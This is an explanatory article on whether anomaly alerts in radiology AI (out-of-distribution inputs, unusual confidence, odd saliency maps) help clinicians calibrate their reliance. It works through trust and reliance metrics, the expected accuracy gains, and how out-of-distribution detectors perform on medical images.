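# Alerts on Unusual AI Inputs and Outputs in Radiology, and Whether They Help Clinicians Trust the AI Appropriately

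## Alerts about the AI itself, and the argument for them

An anomaly alert is a message from a diagnostic AI system about itself. It tells the clinician that an image is unlike the system's training data, that the system's confidence is unusually low or high, or that its explanation looks out of place. These alerts are meant to help clinicians follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) studied whether they do in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, which they believed was the first work on the question. They found that physicians often wanted such alerts, but the two they tested in an experiment did not measurably improve radiologists' accuracy.

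### A chest X-ray with a warning

A physician opens the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough and a fever. Next to it a program shows the word "pneumonia", the figure 80%, a second copy of the X-ray with a coloured patch over part of the right lung, and a red box with a short message that the image differs from the training data. The example combines elements that Radensky and colleagues drew as mock-ups for their interviews. (Their own unusual images came with the prediction "no pneumonia", for which the program showed no coloured map.)

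Pneumonia is an infection of the lung. Healthy lung is full of air and looks dark on an X-ray, while infected lung fills with fluid and shows up as a paler patch, or opacity. Other conditions also cause opacities, which is one reason the program only makes a suggestion and the physician makes the decision. This kind of software is called a clinical decision support system. Its model, here a neural network, learnt the task from training data, a large set of X-rays that experts had already labelled.

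The model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each X-ray, and the program displays "pneumonia" when the score is above a cut-off that the developers choose, called the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model behind the mock-ups correctly labelled 95.2% of X-rays with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and 57.9% of X-rays without it (its specificity). If 200 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the program would display "pneumonia" for 190 of them and for about 337 of the other 800, so almost two in three of its "pneumonia" predictions would be wrong. A physician who knows this has reason to treat "pneumonia" with more caution than "no pneumonia", even before any alert appears.

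Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For their later experiment, the same team raised it to 0.56, which lowered sensitivity to 90.2% and raised specificity to 70.0%. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise enlarged hearts and chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity minus one. By that rule, 0.56 is better than 0.5 (0.602 against 0.531), though a hospital more concerned about missing pneumonia than about giving unnecessary antibiotics might still prefer 0.5.

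The 80% is the model's confidence, on a scale from 50%, where the model leans neither way, to 100%. With the threshold at 0.5, a score of 0.8 would read as 80% confidence in "pneumonia" and a score of 0.2 as 80% confidence in "no pneumonia". *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) explains that a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about eight in ten of its predictions at 80% turn out to be right. The confidence figure on a screen may not be calibrated. Two of the four alerts that Radensky and colleagues mocked up concern this figure. A green box marks unusually high values (97% to 99% in the mock-ups) and a red box marks unusually low ones (53% to 55%), so neither would appear at 80%.

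The coloured patch is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. It doesn't show why those parts mattered. If the colour lies outside the lungs, such as over the neck, the prediction may rest on a feature that happened to accompany pneumonia in the training data. Another of the four alerts, also red, draws attention to such a map. Even an ordinary-looking map deserves some caution. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a study in which some saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 out of 1 at locating disease on chest X-rays.

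The remaining alert in the example, the red box, concerns the input. Machine-learning researchers call an image that differs from the training data an out-of-distribution input. Radensky and colleagues used X-rays that looked like those of children, a known difficulty for models trained on adults. Children make up under 1% of patients (4,558 of 489,743) in the public imaging datasets whose age records Erdman and colleagues could use. Their chests also differ from adults'. In a small child, the heart takes up a larger share of the chest, and the thymus, a gland that is prominent in early childhood, casts a shadow that software can mistake for an enlarged heart, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. When Erdman and colleagues ran their adult-trained models on healthy children under 11, the models falsely identified enlarged hearts more often in younger children.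 In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 20 studies of adult tools used on children's images, and all but two reported worse performance. For small lung nodules, sensitivity fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children.

### Alerts about the patient

Most of the alerts that radiologists see at work are finding alerts, which are about the patient rather than the AI. Programs screen incoming scans for bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the arteries of the lung or a collapsed lung, and move the urgent cases up the reading list. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one hospital deployment where this cut the average time to a report on scans with a lung clot from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

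A radiologist can check a finding alert against the scan, for example by looking for the clot it flagged, and radiologists evidently do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed one clot-detection program over more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists, who agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. An anomaly alert concerns how much to rely on the program's other output, and a radiologist cannot verify it without knowing what the training data contained. Both kinds of alert may appear on the same case, as when a program flags a possible clot and also flags the scan as unlike those it was trained on. But evidence that finding alerts shorten the wait for a report does not show that anomaly alerts improve anyone's judgement of the AI.

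### Trust, reliance and their two failures

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, such as a colleague or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends not only on trust but also on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill. A radiologist may doubt a program but still follow it at the end of a long shift, or trust it but overrule it because the scan looks clear to her.

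Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse, and gave examples from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Readers can over-rely on AI because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over their own reading or other evidence, and under-rely on it because of algorithmic aversion, a mistrust of automated advice as such.

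Appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, means trusting the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Clinicians reading an image don't yet know whether the AI is right, so in practice their trust has to follow its capability, which is how Lee and See framed it. They wanted trust to follow changes in capability as well as match the average. Suppose a program is right on 95% of adults' X-rays and 60% of infants'. A physician who always trusts it according to its average record trusts it too much on infants and slightly too little on adults. Lee and See would say that such trust lacks resolution, because it barely changes in response to large differences in capability. It also lacks temporal specificity, their term for trust that changes with the automation's capability from one moment or situation to the next. They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater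 trust" and to show users how circumstances affect what the automation can do. An anomaly alert is meant to do this for each image.

Radiologists' reliance on AI seems to have room for such correction. In the clot-detection data of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, some radiologists rejected half of the program's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients or skills differed a great deal, at least some of them relied on the program too much or too little.

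### The argument in five premises

Lee and See mostly considered operators who come to know a machine over time. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, considered people who lack that chance. Their main example is a military analyst who has to use an ally's image classifier without having learnt where it fails. They argued that the analyst can adjust trust case by case only if the system reports its uncertainty as well as an explanation. They applied the same argument to radiologists, because hospitals differ in their patients and every model has gaps in its training. Kompa and colleagues similarly argued that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know", so that the physician can discount the prediction, ask a colleague or order another test. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*,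 a 2026 framework paper, also recommends that interfaces communicate confidence, and the reasons for low confidence, so that people know when to scrutinise and when to defer.

For anomaly alerts in radiology, the reasoning comes to five premises:

1. The system can pick out cases in which its prediction is especially likely to be wrong, or especially likely to be right.
2. The alert adds something to the prediction, the confidence figure and the saliency map already on the screen.
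3. Readers who see the alert change how far they follow the AI.
4. On the flagged cases, this change moves the decision towards the better judge, whether human or AI.
5. False alarms, and misplaced trust in the cases without an alert, do not use up the gain.

The argument depends on all of them, but not on whether clinicians like the alerts. Clinicians might welcome a warning that changes none of their decisions, or resent one that saves them from an error.

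Premise 1 is needed because an unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. A detector could recognise every child's X-ray and still be useless for warning of errors if the model did as well on children as on adults. Models also sometimes make errors without showing any sign of uncertainty. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, describes how the model matched an apple to a prosthesis. An input from far outside the training data can resemble something familiar closely enough for the model to be confidently wrong.

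Premise 2 is most clearly needed for the confidence alerts, which appear beside a number the reader can already see. A green box beside "97%" adds the information that 97% is high for this model. That is informative if the model rarely goes above 90%, but much less so if the reader already took 97% as a strong endorsement. The alert for unusual input is more likely to give the reader new information. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself and which more data would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learnt. A faint opacity on an adult's X-ray may leave any reader undecided, however many adults the training data included, whereas a child's X-ray may be clear to a paediatric radiologist but unlike the model's training data. A single confidence figure can hide this difference, and a saliency map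 is no substitute for the alert, because the map may itself be meaningless on an unfamiliar image. The physician will often see that the patient is a child, but she may not know that the model learnt from adults.

Premise 3 connects the alert to the diagnosis. An accurate and informative alert can still leave every decision unchanged, because the reader overlooks it, misunderstands it or had already dismissed the AI's answer. Any change in a decision should also be in the intended direction. A low-confidence alert, or one about the input or the explanation, is a reason to rely less on the AI, and a high-confidence alert is a reason for a reader who disagrees with the AI to look again.

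But relying less on the AI helps only if the reader does better without it, which is premise 4. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports that software for adult chest X-rays was 87.5% accurate on 2,273 X-rays of children. An alert on every one of those images would have described the input correctly, but for about seven in eight it would have given the reader a reason to doubt a correct answer. The software's sensitivity was only 67.2%, so a specialist in children's imaging might well have done better by discounting it, while a physician who seldom reads children's X-rays might have done worse. Unusual images can be hard for people as well as for models, and an alert about the model doesn't indicate how well the reader can interpret the image.

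The last premise extends the argument to all the cases a reader sees, most of which carry no alert. A false alarm here is an anomaly alert on a case that the AI handled correctly. Enough false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which readers pay less attention to all alerts, including the useful ones. Readers may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the AI is right, and check its answer less carefully than they would if the system had no alerts. If 5 cases in 100 carry an alert, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy on the other 95 cancels a gain of 19 points on the 5.

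## How appropriate trust is measured, and when an alert can raise accuracy

To test these premises, researchers need to measure how well people's trust in an AI matches the accuracy of its answers. They have asked people how much they trust the AI, counted how often people agree with it or switch to its answer, and scored people's final decisions for accuracy. These measures can move in opposite directions on the same set of readings, so it matters which of them an alert has improved.

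### Trust, agreement, switching and accuracy

Studies of clinicians mostly measure trust by asking about it. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, reviewed ten studies of whether explanations raise clinicians' trust in AI. In most of them, clinicians rated their trust, or something similar such as their confidence or their intention to use the system, on a scale of five to ten points. Five of the studies found that explanations increased trust, but higher trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it. In one study of 41 physicians and pharmacists, explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's recommendations but didn't help them spot the wrong ones.

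Ratings also predict behaviour rather loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they took its advice (r = 0.43), but explained only 18% of the variation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) used a measure closer to behaviour. Physicians ranked AI outputs by how much they would rely on them, and the top-ranked output counted as trusted. By this measure, over-reliance was 23.9% and under-reliance 4.6% for one system. Ranks are relative, though, so a physician might not act even on the output she ranks first.

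Agreement is easier to observe. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. In hospital records it may be the only measure available, because radiologists don't usually write down what they thought before they saw the program's answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists' disagreement with the clot-detection program fell sharply over the first two years and then levelled off. The fall could have happened because radiologists learnt that the program was usually right, because they stopped checking it, because their hospitals encouraged them to go along with it for fear of missed diagnoses and lawsuits, or some combination of these.

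The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, so experimenters can compute it only if they record the person's answer before showing the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance similarly, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. Neither measure depends on whether the person or the AI was right.

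Final accuracy matters most to patients, and Radensky and colleagues used it as their measure of appropriate trust in the experiment with radiologists. But accuracy can rise without anyone becoming a better judge of the AI. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) write final accuracy as the share of cases in which a person follows correct advice plus the share in which the person overrides wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes/no cases and a person follows it on a random 70% of them. That person is right on 62% of cases (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). Following the AI on a random 90% would raise this to 74%, although the person still can't tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer et al. warned of this effect in an earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*.

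Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Whether the advice was correct or incorrect made no detectable difference to how explanations affected participants' tendency to follow it (p = 0.387). Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them.

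A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. A radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays and gives an answer on each before she sees the AI's. She is right on 85, and the AI is right on 80. She then sees the AI's answers and gives her final answers, once with a plain display and once with a display that makes every AI answer look authoritative.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Finally right, plain display | Finally right, authoritative display |
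|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **86** | **81** |

On a scale of 1 to 7, she rates her trust at 4 with the plain display and 6 with the authoritative one. With the authoritative display, she switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 25 cases where they initially disagreed, up from 7, which raises their final agreement from 82 cases to 89. But her accuracy falls from 86% to 81%, below the 85% she achieves without AI. A developer who looked only at trust and agreement would miss this decline and call the new display a success.

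### Two ratios for the disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements by who was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's advice, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice wrong.

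Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell whether they or the AI was right would score 1 on both. With the authoritative display, the radiologist in the table improves from 0.4 to 0.5 on relative AI reliance but drops from 0.8 to 0.4 on relative self-reliance.

The ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because if the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an observer can't know whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older convention includes these cases and counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong too. By that rule, the five X-rays that both the radiologist and the AI misread would count as over-reliance, although the AI never changed her mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed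 22 experiments and found that ten used the older convention and ten used the ratios, so two studies that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's correct advice in 29.6% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and resisted its wrong advice in 71.9% of the cases where their first answer was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they therefore kept their own answer about as often when they were wrong (about 70%) as when they were right (about 72%), which suggests that they mostly stuck to their first answer. The researchers instead took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

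Relative AI reliance was higher in the group that saw the words behind the AI's prediction highlighted, at 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.5% (p = 0.54). Stated trust barely differed, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it. Across both groups, participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance, so they apparently followed it more whether or not it was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar tradeoff with explanations that included examples. They raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

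Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person and an AI together beat the AI alone only if the person resists wrong advice in more cases than they reject correct advice. With the authoritative display, the radiologist resists wrong advice in 6 cases and rejects correct advice in 5, so she beats the AI by one case. But she does worse than she would have done alone, because she adopts correct advice in only 5 cases and wrong advice in 9. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, reliance is appropriate only if the pair beats both the person and the AI, so a study needs to compare the pair with each of them.

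Calculating the ratios also requires readers to answer first without the AI, which may make them slower to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their low figures on relative AI reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the advice from the start, as many do in practice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices at the task.

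*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) avoids both problems with data from 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. Some radiologists read different cases with and without AI, and others read the same cases both ways in separate sessions. The study counts a reading as right if it agrees with the combined judgment of five expert radiologists. It averages the probabilities they gave for each finding and treats the finding as present if the average is above 50%.

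The choice of reference labels can change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) studied 51 high-school students who looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with an AI assistant. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the images. They judged 23 indeterminate and found osteoarthritis in five of the 25 that the dataset labelled healthy. Measured against the panel's grades on the other 27 images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI, a gain that was no longer statistically significant. If the AI missed the disease on one of the mislabelled images, scoring by the dataset's labels would count a student who followed it as relying appropriately. The panel's grades are also open to dispute, because its members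 often disagreed before they conferred.

### How much accuracy an alert can add

For a yes/no diagnosis, the formula below estimates how much an anomaly alert could achieve even if the system generates it correctly and readers respond to it. The formula is simple arithmetic and does not come from any of these papers.

Let f be the share of all cases that carry the alert, and let d be the share of these flagged cases on which the reader and the AI disagree. The formula assumes that the alert changes nothing when they agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because the diagnosis is yes or no. For these disagreements, let q be the chance that the reader is right and k the chance that the reader keeps their own answer.

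The final answer is right if the reader is right and keeps it, or if the reader is wrong and gives it up. The probability of this is kq + (1 − k)(1 − q), which equals (1 − q) + k(2q − 1). If the alert changes k from k0 to k1, the probability changes by (k1 − k0)(2q − 1). Over the whole caseload, the gain in accuracy is

**gain = f × d × (k1 − k0) × (2q − 1)**

This assumes that when a disagreement is flagged, a radiologist is equally likely to keep her answer whether she or the AI is right. In the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, relative self-reliance is then k and relative AI reliance is 1 − k, so the two add up to 1. In their study, the two added up to 1.01 in the group without explanations and 1.08 in the group with them. A radiologist probably does better than the study's participants, who judged hotel reviews, because she is often surer of an answer when it is right.

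Suppose a reader is 85% accurate and their errors are independent of the AI's. One case in ten carries an alert, which changes k by ten percentage points. A low-confidence alert marks cases where the AI is 55% accurate and makes the reader keep their own answer more often. A high-confidence alert marks cases where the AI is 97% accurate and makes the reader keep their own answer less often.

| On the flagged cases | Low-confidence alert | High-confidence alert |
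|---|---|---|
| Only the reader is right | 38.25% | 2.55% |
| Only the AI is right | 8.25% | 14.55% |
| Disagreements (d) | 46.5% | 17.1% |
| Reader right in a disagreement (q) | 82% | 15% |
| Change in k | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gain per 1,000 cases of all kinds | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Of every 1,000 cases, 100 carry the low-confidence alert, and the reader disagrees with the AI on 46 or 47 of them. Because of the alert, the reader keeps about five answers that they would otherwise have given up. Roughly four of these are right and one is wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers. The high-confidence alert affects fewer than two answers per 1,000 cases, because a good reader rarely disagrees with an AI that is nearly always right.

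The formula can be simplified. The product d × (2q − 1) is the share of flagged cases on which only the reader is right minus the share on which only the AI is right, which equals the reader's accuracy minus the AI's. The gain is therefore f × (k1 − k0) × (reader's accuracy − AI's accuracy), with both accuracies measured on the flagged cases. The reader is 30 percentage points more accurate than the AI on cases flagged by the low-confidence alert, and 12 points less accurate on cases flagged by the high-confidence alert. Even if the low-confidence alert made a reader who always deferred to the AI never defer to it, the gain would be only 30 more correct readings per 1,000 cases.

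Gains of this size are hard to detect. A trial comparing ordinary caseloads with and without the low-confidence alert would need about 220,000 readings per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 per 1,000, assuming the readings are independent. Researchers would need far fewer if they showed mostly flagged cases. If they showed only flagged cases, and readers kept 70% of disputed answers without the alert and 80% with it, about 3,000 readings per arm would be enough. Such a trial would show whether the alert works on the cases it flags, but it would overstate the benefit across an ordinary caseload.

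### When the reader and the AI find the same cases hard

The low-confidence example favors the alert, because it assumes that the reader stays 85% accurate on cases where the AI is close to guessing. Faint opacities and poor images are hard for readers too. If the reader's accuracy on the flagged cases is 70%, the gain falls from 3 per 1,000 to 1.5, and at 60% it falls to 0.5. At 55% the reader is no better than the AI, and the gain disappears. Below that, the alert lowers accuracy by leading the reader to keep answers that are worse than the AI's. The gain from high-confidence alerts shrinks for a similar reason, because images that are easy for the AI are probably easy for the reader too. If the reader is 95% accurate on them, the gain falls from 1.2 per 1,000 to 0.2.

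Overlap between the reader's and the AI's errors matters only if it lowers the reader's accuracy on the flagged cases. Suppose the reader is still 85% accurate on these cases but errs only on images that the AI also gets wrong. The reader and the AI would disagree on 30% of flagged cases instead of 46.5%, but the reader would be right in every disagreement, and the gain would still be 3 per 1,000. A study of low-confidence alerts should therefore report readers' accuracy on the flagged images without AI.

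The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. The assistant's apparent benefit came mostly from the 23 images that the panel judged indeterminate, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted those images either all as diseased or all as healthy. On images like these, it is hard to tell who is right in a disagreement, and therefore hard to estimate q. The chest X-ray data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* would allow a more direct test, because they include radiologists' readings without AI and the AI's predictions for the same cases.

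An alert for unusual input may avoid this problem when the image is routine for the reader, as a child's X-ray is for a paediatric radiologist. But the alert can raise accuracy only if the model becomes less accurate than the reader on those images. The adult software that was still 87.5% accurate on children's X-rays would be more accurate than a reader who is right 85% of the time. An alert that made this reader ten percentage points more likely to keep their own answer would result in 2.5 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 of those X-rays. Accuracy also gives missed and false diagnoses equal weight, while a hospital may consider one worse than the other.

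When the reader and the AI are about equally good, the assumption that the reader can't tell who is right also matters much more. Without it, the gain depends on the two ratios separately. For the reader who is 60% accurate on the flagged cases, paired with an AI that is 55% accurate and makes independent errors, an alert gains 0.5 per 1,000 if it makes the reader keep their own answer ten percentage points more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the alert raises relative self-reliance by ten points and leaves relative AI reliance unchanged, it gains 2.7. Raising both by ten points, perhaps because the reader looks at the scan again more carefully, would gain 4.9.

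Guo and colleagues found the same difficulty when they reanalysed an experiment in which online workers answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The workers' performance suffered a little because they followed the AI somewhat too often, and much more because they followed it on the wrong questions.

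## How a system detects an unusual input or an uncertain output

A detector scores each case and triggers an anomaly alert when the score passes a cut-off. The first premise requires the detector to pick out the AI's likely errors or likely correct answers, but researchers have mostly tested the easier task of recognising unusual images.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar images

A classifier usually has no output for "none of these". We can picture the X-rays that trained a pneumonia model as two clusters of dots on a sheet of paper, one with pneumonia and one without, separated by a line. The model's confidence depends mainly on how far an image lies from the line, so it is near 50% for an image close to the line and high for one deep inside a cluster. But an image far from both clusters may be further from the line than any training image, and the model can be more confident about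 it than about any of them. Training did not correct this because it included no images from that part of the sheet.

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, gave photographs of faces to a model that classifies skin lesions. It labelled every face a vascular lesion. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, describe a model that identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a grasper, its confidence averaged 79% in ordinary frames and 94% in frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. An alert triggered by low confidence would therefore have been less likely to appear on the pig operations.

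An ordinary image can still lead to an uncertain answer, so developers need separate detectors for the input and the output. *AT-CXR* (2025) describes a triage system for chest X-rays that computes how well each image fits a reference set and how confident the classifier is.

### What counts as extreme confidence

A confidence score of 55% is low for any yes/no model, but whether a high score is unusual depends on the model. If a model gives 97% or more on half of its ordinary cases, then 97% is high but typical for that model, and a green box shown at 97% or above would appear on half the caseload.

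To set the cut-off for an alert, developers run the model on ordinary images it was not trained on and choose a percentile of the resulting scores. For detectors of unusual input, Park and colleagues and *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) both describe a cut-off at the 95th percentile, so about one ordinary image in 20 triggers the alert.

Such a rule flags the same share of ordinary cases regardless of how accurate the AI is on them. If an AI is 99% accurate, at least 80% of its least confident 5% of answers must be right, even if all its errors fall among them. So knowing only that an answer is unusual for the model doesn't tell a reader how far to discount it. The developers also have to measure the AI's accuracy on flagged cases, and repeat the process at each hospital, because new patients and scanners can change both the scores and the accuracy.

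### Four ways to compute a score

The two simplest scores use only the model's output. Before it displays a percentage, a neural network computes a raw score s for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

**p(class) = exp(s of that class) / sum of exp(s) over all classes**

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the raw scores are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the confidence is 88%. Scores of 8 and 6, or −3 and −5, also give 88%, because with two classes only the difference between the scores matters. The displayed confidence can therefore be the same whether the evidence is strong for both classes or weak for both.

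The energy score keeps the information that softmax cancels out:

**E = −T × log(sum of exp(s/T) over all classes)**

T is a constant, which Park and colleagues left at 1. For the three pairs of raw scores above, the energy is −2.1, −8.1 and 2.9. The energy is high when no class has a high raw score, which should indicate an unfamiliar image. But if an unfamiliar image produces a high raw score for any class, as the pig operations may have done for "grasper", the energy will be low and the detector will accept the image.

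Mahalanobis distance avoids the raw scores and uses the features, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. The developers first run the training images through the network and record, for each class, the average features (μ), as well as how much the features vary and vary together (the covariance matrix, C). For a new image with features z, the squared distance to a class is

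**D² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)**

and the detector keeps the distance to the nearest class. In plain terms, it measures how far the image is from a typical training image, relative to how much training images normally differ. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among training images and another a standard deviation of 1, and that they vary independently. An image that is 10 units off on the first feature adds 1 to D², but one that is 10 units off on the second adds 100. An image in the far corner of the sheet of paper gets a large distance, however far it is from the line.

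Gram matrices capture which features occur together. At each layer, the network produces a set of grids, and each grid records how strongly one learnt pattern appears at each place in the image. If F is a table with one row per pattern and one column per place, the Gram matrix of order p is

**G = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)**

with the powers applied to each number separately. An entry in G is large when two patterns are strong in the same places, and a higher p gives more weight to the strongest responses. The developers record the lowest and highest value of every entry for each class in the training data. For a new image, the detector adds up how far the entries fall outside the range for the predicted class, over all layers. It can therefore flag an image whose textures are all familiar but appear in an unfamiliar combination.

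### The 2021 test on skin images

Park and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, Gram matrices and energy on the skin-lesion model and on two other models, one for lung sounds and one for Parkinson's tremor. They set each detector to accept 95% of normal inputs and counted how many unusual ones it caught.

| Images given to the skin-lesion model | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
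| Skin lesions from another dataset | 10.1% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Faces | 100% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5.1% |

Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices were almost perfect at detecting images unrelated to skin lesions. They mostly failed to detect lesion images from another dataset, although the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on them. A detector that flags 10% of these shifted images adds little when it also flags 5% of normal ones. Accuracy fell even more on lung sounds from a different stethoscope, from 78.5% to 2.1%, and Mahalanobis distance, the best of the three detectors, flagged fewer than half of the recordings.

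The energy score did badly in almost every test, perhaps because Park and colleagues used it without the extra training that its inventors recommend. Most studies of detectors report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random unusual image as more unusual than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, but a hospital has to use one, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss unusual images. On faces, the energy score had an AUROC of 80% but detected none of the faces at the chosen cut-off.

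For a user study, the team rescaled the output of such detectors to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. This score measures how familiar the input is and is unrelated to the softmax confidence that most programs display.

### Detection on medical images since 2025

Radiology departments have to worry about X-rays from other hospitals more often than photographs of faces. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, lost 20 to 30 points of diagnostic AUROC on two American ones. The differences between these collections are small shifts of the kind that Park and colleagues' detectors missed.

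Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy videos and brain scans. They separated far shifts, such as a heart scan given to a model for Alzheimer's disease, from near ones, such as a brain scan with signs of a stroke. On the near shifts, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 53% and the energy score 49%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Mahalanobis distance reached 79%. The order is usually reversed on everyday photographs, where methods based on the model's output, such as softmax confidence and the energy score, tend to do better.

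The highest figure, 96%, came from a version of Mahalanobis distance that also uses the network's early layers. Gutbrod and colleagues marked this result as potentially misleading because the method responded largely to differences in equipment. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. Such a detector could fail to flag an unfamiliar disease imaged on the hospital's usual scanner.

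Chest X-rays of children, the example in Radensky and colleagues' mock-ups, appear to be easier to detect. Di Salvo and colleagues treated adult X-rays as normal and children's as unusual. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 71.6%, a recent form of Mahalanobis distance had 93.1%, and their method, MaRS, had 94.0%. MaRS trains a small network to compress and rebuild the features of normal images, then applies Mahalanobis distance to whatever the network fails to rebuild. But the adults' and children's X-rays came from different public collections, so the detectors may partly have recognised differences in equipment instead of age.

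No method was reliable on all five of Di Salvo and colleagues' benchmarks. MaRS scored only 59.2% on an unfamiliar type of skin lesion. Its false-positive rate averaged 42.7% across the benchmarks at a true-positive rate of 95%, so it misjudged more than four in ten images of one kind when set to get 95% of the other kind right. ViM, a hybrid method that ranked second to the disputed winner in Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison, came last on the chest X-rays with 59.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that the winner of a published benchmark will work on another type of image.

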